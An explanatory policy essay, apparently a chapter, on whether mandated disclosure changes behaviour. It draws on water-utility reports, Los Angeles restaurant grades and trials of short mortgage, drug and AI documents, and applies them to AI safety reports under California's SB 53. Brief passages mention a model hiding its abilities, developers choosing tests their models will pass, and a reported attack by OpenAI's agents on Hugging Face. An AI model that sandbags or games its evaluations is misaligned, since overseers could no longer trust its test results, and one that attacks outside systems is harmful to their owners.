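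However, one of their checks weakens the idea that a newspaper notice is enough. When they excluded utilities serving 10,000 people or more and fully controlled for size, they could no longer detect an effect. The large utilities, which all had to mail their reports, may therefore account for much of the national result.

### Why utilities might have responded

Pressure from customers' spending is the least likely explanation. Some households buy bottled water after a violation, but Baker and colleagues estimated that drinking accounts for only about 3% of household water use. A utility would therefore lose few sales even if every customer stopped drinking its water.

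Customers can also complain to officials or vote against them. Bennear and Olmstead, in their commentary on the Massachusetts study, thought utilities were probably responding to this political pressure or the fear of it. They doubted the reports had taught utilities anything, because utilities already had to monitor their water and report violations to the state.

By 2023, Baker and colleagues favoured the explanation that utility staff had learned to prevent violations and made lasting improvements to their processes, which two of them had once considered unlikely. They thought political pressure was a less likely explanation because it would presumably vary between communities, and the national data showed no consistent difference in the effect by customers' income, race, education or voting. They had no data on what utilities did internally, so they could not test their explanation directly.

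Learning from compiling the report cannot by itself explain why larger utilities improved more, because small utilities had to compile one too. Managers may have fixed problems they already knew about to avoid having to announce a violation. Political pressure also remains a possible explanation, since the researchers had data only on each utility's county, not on the people it served.

Customers seem to matter more in some other industries. Baker and colleagues cite research on electricity companies that had to disclose their fuel mix. The companies shifted towards cleaner fuels, and those that mainly served households shifted more. Paper mills in India, especially those in richer areas, also cut pollution after a programme rated their environmental performance.

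### Cleaner water or a cleaner record

A utility can reduce its recorded violations without making its water safer. In an entry on Grantome, a database of research grants, Bennear and Olmstead describe one way to do this. A utility could delay a test when contamination is likely and accept a procedural violation for the missed test, which would alarm customers less than a report of bacteria.

Bennear and others later found that some Massachusetts utilities sampled strategically to avoid violations. Collecting the paper records for that one state took a year. Baker and colleagues could not do the same for more than 46,000 utilities, so strategic sampling may account for part of the national fall.

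The federal records also have gaps. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated that states correctly reported 76% of health-based violations to the EPA but only 16% of monitoring violations. Omissions unrelated to a utility's size would mainly make an effect harder to detect. The records would show a false improvement if states became worse at reporting violations by larger utilities after 1998, but there is no evidence that this happened.

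Utilities could also have reduced bacteria by using more disinfectant, which reacts with other substances in the water to form chemicals that may cause cancer. Baker and colleagues found no increase in violations of the limits on these chemicals, but such violations were very rare, and some by-products of other disinfection methods had no legal limit until 2002.

These studies are good evidence that mandated disclosure can change the organisation that has to disclose. They measured violations rather than illness, so the benefit to public health is inferred from utilities breaking standards less often.

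### Letter grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens on three consecutive evenings. A month later the county's Board of Supervisors voted unanimously for grade cards, and inspectors began issuing them on 16 January 1998. Restaurants received an A for a score of 90–100, a B for 80–89 and a C for 70–79. If a restaurant scored below 70, its card showed the numerical score instead of a letter.

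Inspectors started at 100 and deducted points for each violation, such as five for food at the wrong temperature and three for signs of cockroaches. They visited each restaurant about twice a year. Each of the county's 88 cities could decide whether to make restaurants display the card, and by the end of 1998 most restaurants were in cities that required it.

In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), the economists Jin and Leslie matched inspections from 1996 to 1998 with confidential sales-tax records for 13,544 restaurants. Average scores rose from about 75 to about 90 over those three years, but the county also changed its scoring method twice. The first change, in July 1997, removed the inspector's overall impression from the score and raised the average by about 8 points before any grade cards existed.

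After allowing for these changes, Jin and Leslie estimated that compulsory cards raised scores by 4.4 points. Scores rose by 3.25 points where display was voluntary. Restaurants in those cities may have been preparing for display to become compulsory, so the small difference does not prove that requiring display was unnecessary.

Diners responded to hygiene grade cards. Before 1998, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its hygiene score. With compulsory cards, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and by 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by about 1% at those with a C. At an average restaurant, the increase for an A came to nearly $15,000 a year.

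In their third and best-known finding, Jin and Leslie estimated that compulsory grade cards had reduced hospital admissions for food poisoning in Los Angeles by about 20%. They compared these admissions with those for food poisoning in the rest of California and with admissions for other digestive disorders.

### The dispute over food poisoning

That 20% figure was very influential. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) counted nearly 30 jurisdictions that had adopted restaurant grading since the study came out. Officials or commentators had cited the food-poisoning finding in 61% of the adoption debates they identified.

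Ho and colleagues had also believed the finding. While designing a randomised trial of restaurant grades in Seattle, they discovered that hospital admissions for food poisoning vary so much by chance that even a 20% fall would be hard to detect. To find out why such a fall had been detectable in Los Angeles, they collected hospital records for 1983–2009 and reports of salmonella, the leading cause of these admissions, going back to 1964.

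The longer records show that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history struck Southern California just before 1995, when Jin and Leslie's study period began. Investigators traced it mainly to contaminated eggs from one large ranch, and egg producers responded with testing, vaccination and stricter safety rules. Salmonella was therefore already declining across Southern California when Los Angeles introduced its grades.

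The table gives reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people in Los Angeles and in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants.

| Year | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998, first year of grades in Los Angeles | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

The rate fell by about 20% in Los Angeles in 1998 and by about 41% in Orange County. Ho and colleagues then applied Jin and Leslie's original method to the rest of Southern California, as though those counties had introduced grades in 1998. The method produced almost the same "effect" there, although none of those counties had changed its grading policy.

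They also found that the statistical model wrongly assumed food poisoning and other digestive disorders followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. Food poisoning was falling there while the other disorders were rising, so averaging the two hid much of the fall in food poisoning and made Los Angeles look more unusual than it was.

Correcting the model still left an estimated fall of about 18% in Los Angeles compared with the rest of California. The effect disappeared when Ho and colleagues used Southern California for the comparison. It also lost statistical significance when they kept the statewide comparison but added campylobacter, another common cause of food poisoning, to the list of illnesses.

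In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that food-poisoning admissions had fallen in Los Angeles relative to the rest of the state. The difference was pronounced when they compared Los Angeles with central and Northern California, but not significant when they compared it with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that grading in Los Angeles might also have benefited neighbouring counties, which would make those counties a poor comparison.

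Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) argued in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* that this was implausible. Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles, and San Diego is about as far from Los Angeles as Hartford is from New York. Inspectors needed months to visit more than 20,000 restaurants, so any benefit should have appeared first in Los Angeles and spread gradually. Instead, the model estimated an effect of the same size across the region in the first quarter of 1998. The decline had already begun in 1994.

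The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. According to Handan-Nader and Ho, Jin and Leslie accepted that the corrected model was more trustworthy and that Los Angeles had followed the same trend as the rest of Southern California. The outbreak explains that shared trend better than benefits from grading do, so the 20% estimate should no longer count as evidence that disclosure improves health.

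The new results do not rule out a modest health benefit from the grades. The margin of error in the longer comparison with Southern California runs from roughly a 14% fall in food-poisoning admissions to a 23% rise.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the effects on scores and revenue, so those findings stand. But Jin and Leslie had relied on the hospital data to show that scores rose because kitchens had become cleaner, not just because inspectors had become more lenient. Without the hospital result, the higher scores are much weaker evidence of better hygiene.

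### Lenient and inconsistent inspectors

Jin and Leslie had seen signs of leniency themselves. Scores formed a smooth curve before the grade cards, but afterwards they spiked sharply at 90, the lowest score that earns an A. Some restaurants may have aimed only for 90, but Jin and Leslie thought it more plausible that inspectors were overlooking a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short.

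This is easy to understand because a B instead of an A cost a restaurant about 5% of its revenue, or around $13,000 a year for an average one, and a single point could decide the grade. A minor fault that an inspector would once have recorded for the county's files could now also reduce the owner's income.

The law professor Daniel Ho found grade inflation in San Diego, which has graded restaurants since 1947. When nearly every restaurant has an A, the grade no longer helps diners choose between them, though it may still deter restaurants from falling below the standard.

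New York introduced letter grades in July 2010. Ho, in *Fudging the nudge* (2012), found large inconsistencies between the city's inspectors. A restaurant's grade could therefore depend partly on which inspector visited, and its next grade was a poor guide to whether its kitchen had changed. According to a later summary by Ho and his colleagues, he also concluded that grading had distorted how the city used its enforcement resources.

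Outsiders could find these problems because cities released the results of individual inspections. Ho argued that such data let researchers and other intermediaries check how well an inspection system works and explain the results to consumers. But New York did not disclose what type of inspection each record came from, so Ho's team had to write a program to work it out.

Grading can also be unfair in ways the score doesn't show. The Transparency Policy Project notes complaints that Los Angeles' rules conflict with standard preparation methods in some ethnic cuisines, which puts those restaurants at a disadvantage.

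Inflation and inconsistency make a grade less reliable, but publishing it can do more direct harm when the organisation being graded controls what goes into it. Ho and colleagues cite research on published heart-surgery results, which concluded that the reports had made patients worse off overall because of how hospitals selected patients. A hospital can improve its figures by avoiding the sickest people, and an AI developer could similarly choose tests that its model is likely to pass.

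### A long report at home and one letter at the door

A water report arrives once a year, covers events that may be many months old and gives most readers no decision to make. A restaurant grade takes a second to read and appears while a diner can still go elsewhere. If Fung and colleagues are right about why disclosure works, grades should influence the public much more than water reports do, and the revenue figures support this.

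People can also respond more strongly to the same information if they see it while choosing a restaurant. San Francisco worked with researchers to display restaurants' hygiene scores on the review site Yelp. *Digitizing Disclosure* found that the scores reduced people's intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% compared with better ones. A prominent alert for the worst restaurants reduced it by a further 9%. Restaurants that received an alert were also less likely to get a second one. The two percentages measure intentions, not meals sold, but they suggest that people will use a hygiene rating if it appears where they are already looking.

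Diners had to notice the hygiene cards for revenue to change, so the market pressure on restaurants depended on people reading them. Water utilities improved without that pressure, apparently before the first report reached a customer. They may still have expected a local reporter, councillor or angry resident to read it. The water studies therefore suggest that a large readership is unnecessary, but they can't show that utilities would have improved if they had been certain nobody would read the reports.

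### Whether AI safety tests meet the same conditions

California's transparency reports resemble water reports more than restaurant grades, since they are long, technical and rarely at hand when someone opens a chatbot. If publishing them changes how AI developers behave, it will probably be because managers dislike disclosing bad results or because a few experts read the reports. Water utilities had some advantages that AI developers lack.

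| Condition | Drinking water | Los Angeles restaurants | AI safety tests under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable measure | National limits for each contaminant | County points system, changed twice within nine months | Each developer chooses its own tests and thresholds |
| Who measures | The utility, which reports violations to the state | County inspectors | The developer, with outside evaluators if it wishes |
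| Alternative for an unhappy reader | Bottled water or moving house | Another restaurant | Another developer for customers, but none for bystanders |
| Consequence of a bad result | The utility has broken a legal standard | The county can close the worst restaurants | None under SB 53, unless the developer has broken its own framework |

The most serious problem is the lack of a stable measure. Los Angeles changed its inspection method in July 1997, and this moved the average score almost twice as much as the grade cards did. Researchers could correct for the change only because they knew its date and the new rules. AI developers often change their tests from one model to the next, so a better result may mean that the model is safer, that the test is easier or that the developer ran it differently. Developers usually don't report the settings readers would need to tell which.

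An outside inspector would help, but the restaurant cases show that inspectors need checking too. Los Angeles County let restaurant owners pay $161 for at most one extra inspection a year, and kept a record of it. SB 53 does not limit how often a developer can repeat a test before publication or require it to publish every attempt. If California introduced a pass mark for AI models, results just above the mark would deserve the same suspicion as restaurant scores of exactly 90.

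Customers' ability to switch seems less important for changing the discloser's behavior, since water customers had almost no alternative and violations still fell. But every violation in a water report was also a breach of a binding standard, which the utility had to admit to its customers. Bennear and Olmstead described disclosure as a complement to existing regulation and said further research was needed to show whether it could replace that regulation. An AI developer that publishes a worrying test result may have broken no rule, so its managers have less reason to be embarrassed.

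It will also be much harder to find out whether AI disclosure laws work. The national water study could detect a drop of one violation per utility every 26 years because it covered 46,900 utilities and had a long record from before the law. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, and most were publishing system cards before SB 53 took effect. Researchers will have to rely on evidence from inside the companies, such as records showing that staff added tests or managers delayed releases because they knew the company would have to publish the results.

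## Short formats tested against long ones: mortgages, medicines, funds and AI systems

A restaurant's hygiene grade is easy to use because it is a single letter. Reducing an AI safety report to one letter would lose almost everything in it, but a developer could put a page of key results at the front. SB 53 does not require such a page. The best evidence on how much one might help comes from trials in which researchers gave some people the usual document and others a redesigned one, then asked both groups the same questions. These trials show only what people can learn from a document once they have opened it.

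### Mortgage forms

American borrowers used to receive two forms soon after applying for a mortgage. One set out the cost of credit and the other estimated the fees for completing the loan. In *Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures*, Lacko and Pappalardo (2007) compared these forms with a prototype developed for their study. Both worked for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers. The three-page prototype listed all the main costs on the first page and the details on the other two.

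In late 2005, they gave 819 recent mortgage borrowers the papers for two invented loans. People with the existing forms answered 61% of the questions correctly, and people with the prototype answered 80%. The share who got at least 70% of the questions right was 29% with the existing forms and 80% with the prototype. For some of the questions, the table gives the share of people who answered incorrectly.

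| What borrowers had to identify | Wrong with existing forms | Wrong with prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Total up-front charges | 87% | 22% |
| Charges for optional credit insurance | 74% | 30% |
| Penalty for refinancing in two years' time | 68% | 44% |
| Amount borrowed | 51% | 13% |
| Which of two loans cost less | 37% | 24% |
| A large final payment | 30% | 30% |

The prototype helped most where it added up figures for borrowers or stated a fact plainly. It gave the total up-front charges as one figure, which the law did not require. It also stated whether the loan had a penalty for early repayment, whereas the existing form said only that the borrower "may" have to pay one.

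The gain was smaller when people had to pick the cheaper loan, the question closest to a real decision. About a quarter of those with the prototype still got it wrong. The prototype also highlighted the balloon payment, a large final payment, but 30% of people missed it with either form. A change that looks obviously helpful may do nothing, and designers can only find out by testing it.

Lacko and Pappalardo also arranged interviews with 36 recent borrowers, most of whom brought some of their own loan papers. At first, almost all were satisfied with their mortgages. During the interviews, many discovered charges or penalties in their loans. Some had looked for a loan without these features and had been sure they had found one. A survey that asked only whether they were happy with their mortgage would have missed this. For the same reason, a trial in which readers say they like a new format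 is weak evidence that they understand it.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over the mortgage forms in 2011. It developed replacements through ten rounds of consumer testing, then commissioned a larger trial, described in Kleimann Communication Group's *Know Before You Owe* (2013). In the trial, 858 people in 20 locations used either the old forms or the new ones. Those with the old forms answered 59.3% of 39 questions correctly, and those with the new forms answered 76.2%.

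| Task | Correct with old forms | Correct with new forms | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two loan offers | 57.3% | 81.4% | 24.1 |
| Understand one offer | 70.0% | 80.5% | 10.5 |
| Compare an offer with the final terms | 54.9% | 69.0% | 14.1 |
| Understand the final terms | 42.1% | 68.5% | 26.4 |

The CFPB cut the form for the initial offer from five pages to three and kept the form for the final terms at about five, yet people's understanding of the final terms improved much more. People answered different questions about the two documents, so the gains are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that a form can become much clearer without becoming shorter.

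The new forms also contained more information than the old ones, mainly because Congress had added requirements. The CFPB wrote in *A final rule that makes mortgage disclosure better for consumers* that cutting pages would have been wrong if it had made the forms more confusing.

People did worse with the new forms on four questions, but the difference was statistically significant only for the one about the costs of completing the loan. The CFPB worked out why people were getting that question wrong, changed the form and tested the change before it issued the final rule. SB 53 has no equivalent step, so a developer can publish a transparency report without checking whether anyone outside the company understands it.

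Participants in the CFPB trial worked in a quiet room under supervision, with about 50 minutes to answer the questions. Real borrowers may be tired, hurried or worried about losing the house, and Kleimann Communication Group acknowledged that the results might not apply to them. The CFPB later assessed the forms in actual use and, according to the mortgage lenders' trade publication MBA NewsLink, found mixed but on balance favourable evidence. The forms had made it easier for consumers to find key facts and compare offers, but lenders had spent sizeable sums introducing them.

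### Medicines

American prescription drug advertisements have traditionally included a "brief summary" of medical information. The physicians Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch wanted to replace it with a drug facts box, a table comparing outcomes for people who take the drug and people who do not. They tested the box in two randomised trials published in 2009.

HealthDay's *Ads Featuring 'Drug Facts Box' Help Educate Consumers* described the first trial, which used advertisements for two kinds of heartburn medicine. The second used advertisements for heart disease drugs. The trials had 231 and 219 participants aged 35 to 70, according to the health website The Doctor Will See You Now. Participants received printed advertisements and returned their answers by post, so they read the advertisements at home rather than in a laboratory.

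In the heart-drug trial, 72% of people with the box correctly identified how much one drug reduced the risk of a heart attack, compared with 9% of people with the ordinary summary. Dartmouth Medicine reported that 65% of people with the ordinary summary overestimated the benefit at least tenfold. The researchers, quoted by the medical news site HCPLive, wrote that most people chose the right drug with the box's data and the wrong one without it.

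However, the box also gave figures on how well the drug worked, which the other group did not have, so many people in that group could only guess. *Risk communication in tables versus text*, a randomised trial, points out that most studies of fact boxes did not give the comparison group the same information, so they cannot separate the effect of a table from the effect of the extra facts in it.

Experts have also disagreed about how much the trials prove. *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People's Comprehension* reports that a German guideline on health information found only two small trials that met its standards. Both favoured fact boxes, but the guideline made no clear recommendation. A more confident review, *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, concludes that the boxes improve both comprehension and decisions. Woloshin, who helped invent the box,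 co-wrote the review.

That review includes a box for aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug. According to the box, the two main trials, taken together, found no meaningful difference between the drug and a placebo in memory, reasoning or daily functioning. The box also gives figures for serious harms, including swelling or bleeding in the brain. A patient who saw only a list of side effects might assume that the drug's benefits outweighed them.

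Even a short label can fail to inform people. Over-the-counter medicines in the United States carry a standard label, and Catlin and Brass (2018) reviewed how well people understand it in *The Effectiveness of Nonprescription Drug Labels in the United States*. They found that it works poorly when readers have to combine several pieces of information. Someone with a cold might need to check a medicine against their age, their blood pressure and another pill they take, and could understand every line but still be unsure whether to take it. The label also adapts badly to the needs of older people and people who have trouble reading.

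### Fund documents

In an experiment, the economist John Beshears and others tested the summary prospectus, a short document that American mutual funds can give investors instead of the full prospectus. People who received the summary saved time but chose much the same funds as people who received the full document.

Saving time helps investors, especially those who would have read the full prospectus, but the summaries did not lead them to choose better funds. The drug facts box may have done better in trials because it gave people a comparison they had lacked, while a fund summary mostly repeats facts from the full prospectus. Investors who do not know which facts should affect their choice may just reach the same decision sooner. The experiment on simplified privacy notices, which also left behaviour unchanged, fits this explanation.

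### The impact assessment card

The most relevant AI trial is *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025), by a team based mainly at Nokia Bell Labs. The team used three focus groups to help develop a one-page card, then compared it with a longer report. The card describes an AI system's purpose, data, benefits, risks and safeguards, and lists where readers can report a problem.

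The 235 participants, all US residents, were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public. The public group broadly matched the American population in age, sex and race. The researchers invented two supermarket systems, one to recognise customers' faces at the checkout and one to read number plates in the car park. Each person used the card for one system and the report for the other. The report covered the same subjects as the card but described them more fully, which makes this a fairer test of format than the drug trials.

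Participants then wrote an email of 50 to 250 words for or against the system. Developers and compliance experts wrote to an ethics committee. Members of the public wrote to the organisation using the system, to thank it or ask it to remove the system. Two of the researchers scored each email from 1 to 5 without knowing whether the writer had used the card or the report. The average score was 3.33 with the card and 2.12 with the report.

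| | Developers | Compliance experts | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email quality, report | 2.17 | 2.31 | 1.91 |
| Email quality, card | 3.53 | 3.59 | 2.92 |
| Average time, report | 7 min 40 s | 9 min 55 s | 6 min 34 s |
| Average time, card | 6 min 5 s | 7 min 24 s | 5 min 26 s |
| Usability out of 100, report | 59 | 58 | 49 |
| Usability out of 100, card | 67 | 69 | 63 |
| Preferred the card | 58% | 58% | 70% |

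Members of the public who used the card wrote better emails, on average, than developers or compliance experts who used the report. The groups had slightly different tasks, so the comparison is rough. But it suggests that long AI reports are also hard for people with technical knowledge, and that experts would benefit from a short version too.

The scoring may have favoured the card. To earn a 5, an email had to make a clear recommendation and support it with varied arguments, on topics such as risks, data, benefits and safeguards. The card has a labelled section for each of these, so a writer could score well by taking one point from every section. The sections could be helpful, because people assessing a system often overlook its benefits or its data. But they could also let someone who had understood little write an email that looked complete.

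Compliance experts made slightly more arguments with the card (3.26 on average) than with the report (2.95), but this increase was small compared with the gain in their scores and does not explain the whole difference. The CFPB had similarly found that people gave more reasons and comments about their choice of loan with its new mortgage forms (3.09 on average) than with the old ones (2.68).

Whether the supermarket should use the system had no correct answer, so the study measured how well people argued in their emails, unlike the mortgage trials, which measured whether people had the facts right. A card that led everyone to write a persuasive email for a dangerous system could have received the same scores.

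The two raters agreed on 85% of their scores and discussed the rest with the wider team. They did not know which document each writer had used, but they belonged to the team that had designed the card and might have recognised its phrases in some emails. The study also did not test what people remembered a week or a month later.

Its results are harder to apply to frontier safety reports for two other reasons. People took under ten minutes on average to read the report and write their email, so even the "long" document was much shorter than a system card. A card might save far more time when the alternative is a very long report, but it would also have to leave out far more. The invented systems were also easy to imagine, since most people have used a supermarket checkout, whereas few readers have seen a model hide its abilities or help with a cyberattack.

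Some participants wanted more detail. One developer found the card a little simple and suspected that something was missing. A compliance expert preferred the report because its fuller account of risks and safeguards allowed a thorough analysis. Bogucka and colleagues do not suggest dropping the longer report, especially where a company has to prove that it complies with the law, and their card links to it with a QR code.

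### Other tests of AI documents

Many AI developers publish a model card, a document that describes a model's uses, performance and limits and is usually much shorter than a frontier developer's system card. Bogucka and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Vanessa Bracamonte and others showed long and short versions to people who were not AI experts. Readers found the short version easier to understand, but it made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy. These were only impressions, so they do not prove that readers of the short card knew more. A designer who aimed only to increase trust might choose the version that readers found harder to understand.

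Small changes to how test results are presented can make them easier to understand. One study redesigned the tables that show how often a program classifies things correctly and incorrectly. Non-experts understood the tables better when the labels referred to the situation and arrows showed the reading order. In a facial-recognition test, for example, "wrong person accused of theft" would be clearer to most people than "false positive".

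Other researchers have focused on what the documents should contain. In *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 240 popular open-source AI projects and organised the information into 217 items in eight sections. Their template includes scores that developers can use to decide which items to fill in first and how much is enough. They based the scores partly on how often existing projects report each item. This makes the template realistic, but items that developers seldom disclose could get low priority even if readers need them.

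Researchers can also ask readers what they need. The design of Evaluation Cards, the system for displaying published test results, is based on interviews. Interviews can uncover missing information, but researchers also need to ask questions with right answers, because the mortgage borrowers who had misunderstood their loans were still happy with them.

No one appears to have published a trial of how well people understand a frontier developer's safety report, or whether a summary would help them. Such a trial would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give some people the whole of a real system card, some a one-page summary of it, and some the summary with links to the full text. They could ask factual questions, including what the developer had not tested, and then ask which of two models a hospital should buy.

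The researchers would have to change one thing at a time to find out why one version worked better. *Words or numbers?* brings together ten trials in which the drug leaflets differed only in how they expressed the frequency of side effects. A similar trial could give some people an AI test result in words and others the same result in figures.

### A real safety result in three sentences

The system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, the OpenAI model that the Midas Project complained about in February 2026, shows what a summary can keep and what it loses. A plain version of the disputed result might read:

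OpenAI rates GPT-5.3-Codex "high" for cybersecurity risk, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI's own experts judged from indirect tests that the model cannot work independently for long periods. The company has no definitive test of this ability.

Most people could read this in about 15 seconds. It covers the kind of test, how the model compares with earlier ones, the uncertainty and who made the judgement, but it leaves out some information about each.

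| Element | In the summary | What a reader still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Test | "Indirect tests" | Which tests, with what settings, and how closely they track the ability in question |
| Comparison | First OpenAI model rated "high" | How models from other companies compare, and that an earlier OpenAI model had already led benchmarks of autonomous work |
| Uncertainty | No definitive test | How likely the experts are to be wrong |
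| Who judged it | OpenAI's own experts | How independent they were of the managers who wanted to release the model |

The summary also doesn't explain that the judgement mattered because OpenAI relied on it to release the model without the disputed safeguards. A fourth sentence could say, "OpenAI therefore decided that the model did not need certain extra safeguards, and a watchdog group disagrees."

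A developer writing its own summary would have little reason to add that sentence. The other three would be accurate without it, and most readers would not notice the omission. A short summary can therefore be entirely accurate and still leave out the decision readers would most want to question.

Results with numbers raise a different problem. Suppose, in an invented test, that a new model breaks into a simulated computer network in 18 of 60 attempts, and that its predecessor succeeded in 6 of 60. A summary could give those two results in one sentence. The success rate rose from 10% to 30%, an increase of 20 percentage points, and the usual margin of error for the increase is

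1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 60 + 0.1 × 0.9 / 60) ≈ 0.14

The true increase could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 34 percentage points. "Three times as likely to break in" would be correct but would hide that uncertainty.

The formula also treats every attempt as independent. Suppose the developer had the new model try to break into six networks, ten times each. The model might have broken into every network three times, which would mean that each has some weakness the model occasionally finds. Or it might have broken into two networks nine times each and never entered the other four, which would mean that two are in serious danger and four have held up so far. Both patterns produce 18 successes in 60 attempts. A company defending its own network would need to know which one occurred, and would have to consult the full report to find out.

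### Which features helped

The medicine trials support giving absolute numbers. Suppose a drug reduces heart attacks from 20 to 15 in every 1,000 people. An advertiser could truthfully claim that it prevents a quarter of heart attacks. A reader might take this to mean that 250 of every 1,000 patients benefit, when the real figure is five. Tenfold overestimates like those in the heart-drug trial are easy to understand if people don't have the absolute figure.

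Likewise, an AI developer that reduces harmful answers from 2 to 1 in every 1,000 dangerous requests can announce a 50% improvement, but the model would still give 10,000 harmful answers to ten million such requests. Bogucka and colleagues also cite research showing that people who struggle with numbers understand "3 out of 10" better than "30%".

Words are a poor substitute for numbers because people differ widely in what they think a word such as "rare" means. Many AI safety frameworks use "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them. A summary that repeated these words would be short and easy to read, but two readers could understand the risk very differently.

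Comparison helps readers judge whether a number is large. *Alternative package leaflets improve people's understanding of drug side effects* tested leaflets that included versions of the drug facts box. A conventional leaflet may list headaches as a side effect without saying how many people get headaches anyway. If 12% of people taking a drug have headaches and 11% of people taking a placebo do, the drug is probably responsible for few of the headaches.

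A safety test needs a similar reference point. If 40% of volunteers completed a dangerous laboratory task with a model's help, readers should also learn how many completed it using only the internet. The difference between the two groups better measures what the model adds. Comparing developers would be harder, because SB 53 lets each choose its own tests, and better formatting cannot make the results of different tests comparable.

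Putting a summary before the details also looks promising. The FTC's prototype did this with its three pages, and the impact assessment card does it with a link. But these trials tested complete designs, so they cannot show how much the layering contributed. Many readers will never look past the summary, so it has to include any warning that would change their decision.

### When a short version misleads

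People can misread a simple label. The impact assessment card has a box for the system's risk category under the EU's AI Act. The face-recognition checkout is "high" risk because of how it uses biometric data, and the number-plate reader is "limited" risk. These are legal categories rather than test results, but a shopper could reasonably take "limited risk" to mean that someone had tested the system and found few errors.

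The company may also choose the results that make it look best. If a new model does better than its predecessor on eight safety tests and worse on two, the company could report only the three largest improvements without saying anything false. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risks might apply to such a summary, but the law's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith would give the company a defence.

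Lawmakers could reduce this problem by deciding in advance what must appear on the first page. The CFPB's mortgage form has a line for the balloon payment and another for the early-repayment penalty, and the lender must answer yes or no to each. A lender cannot leave out the line because the answer is embarrassing. An AI summary could have similar lines:

- Did anyone outside the company run or check the dangerous-capability tests?
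- Did the model do worse than its predecessor on any safety test?
- Did the company change a test or threshold since its last model?
- Did the company release the model without a safeguard that its framework mentions for this level of risk?

For GPT-5.3-Codex, the last question would have alerted readers to the disputed safeguards, even if OpenAI had then explained why it thought they were unnecessary. The questions would need testing, since 30% of borrowers overlooked a balloon payment even though the FTC's prototype highlighted it. A developer could also answer all four accurately after running weak tests, so experts would still need the full report.

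## Whether disclosure makes people trust AI developers

A reader who understands a safety report may still not believe it. California's legislators expected the better information provided under SB 53 to increase public trust. But "trust" can mean trust in AI systems, in the companies that build them, or in a particular safety claim. Someone may use a chatbot every day, distrust the company behind it, and still believe the company's report that a model failed a test, because companies rarely invent bad news about themselves.

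*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a 2023 national survey to measure Americans' trust in government, AI companies and AI technology separately. People who trusted the government more tended to favour regulation, while those who trusted AI companies or the technology more were less inclined to support restrictions. The survey can't show which attitude came first. But if disclosure made people trust developers more than the evidence justified, it might also weaken support for rules that would protect the public.

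### Trust in AI and in its makers

In a survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness in technology, Gallup asked Americans whether they trusted AI to make fair and unbiased decisions. Vigers and Lall reported in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 2% trusted it "fully" and 29% "somewhat", while 60% distrusted it. Among people who use AI, 46% trusted it. Public Citizen dates the poll to September 2025.

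The two organisations surveyed another 3,152 adults in June 2026. According to Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), many more people were using AI and considered themselves knowledgeable about it, but trust in it remained low and had hardly changed. Users may therefore trust AI more than non-users do partly because people who already trust it are more willing to use it.

Trust in the companies is also low. In November 2026, 33% of American adults said they had confidence in tech leaders, a lower share than for the other groups in the survey (Pew Research Center, *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders*, 2026). A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults in September found that 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). In Britain, about three in five people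 told YouGov they were not fans of the AI giants (Hale, *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, 2026).

Surveys also often ask whether people trust businesses to use AI responsibly. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted them "a lot" or "some" to do so, down from 31% in 2025. This is weak evidence of trust in developers, because the question covers any bank or shop that uses someone else's model.

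These results do not show whether SB 53 has changed anyone's mind. The Reuters/Ipsos poll took place two months after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and 69% of those polled had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. A safety report would have had to influence people who were also hearing much more dramatic news.

### Whom people want to test AI

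The 2025 Gallup survey is the source of the often-repeated finding that Americans prefer independent experts to companies testing their own AI. The shares choosing independent experts, the government and each company add up to 157%, so respondents could evidently choose more than one tester. Many may want outsiders to check a company's tests rather than replace those tests.

Two polls from June 2026 approached the question differently. *AI Toplines* (2026) came from the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, and *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) came from Verasight, a polling company.

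| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | US adults, nationally representative | Who should run safety tests before release? | Independent experts 72%, government 48%, each company 37% |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters | Rely mostly on companies' own tests, or create a formal review before wide release? | Company tests 20%, formal review 68% |
| Verasight | 1,690 US adults | Require independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment? | Support 89%, oppose 11% |

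The wording probably affected the answers. The AI Policy Institute's first option combined company testing with a government that steps in "mainly after problems occur". Someone who was content with company tests but wanted officials to act sooner had no suitable answer. The question also compared the formal review to the one for new medicines, which may have made the review more attractive. Verasight mentioned no costs and reported no undecided answers.

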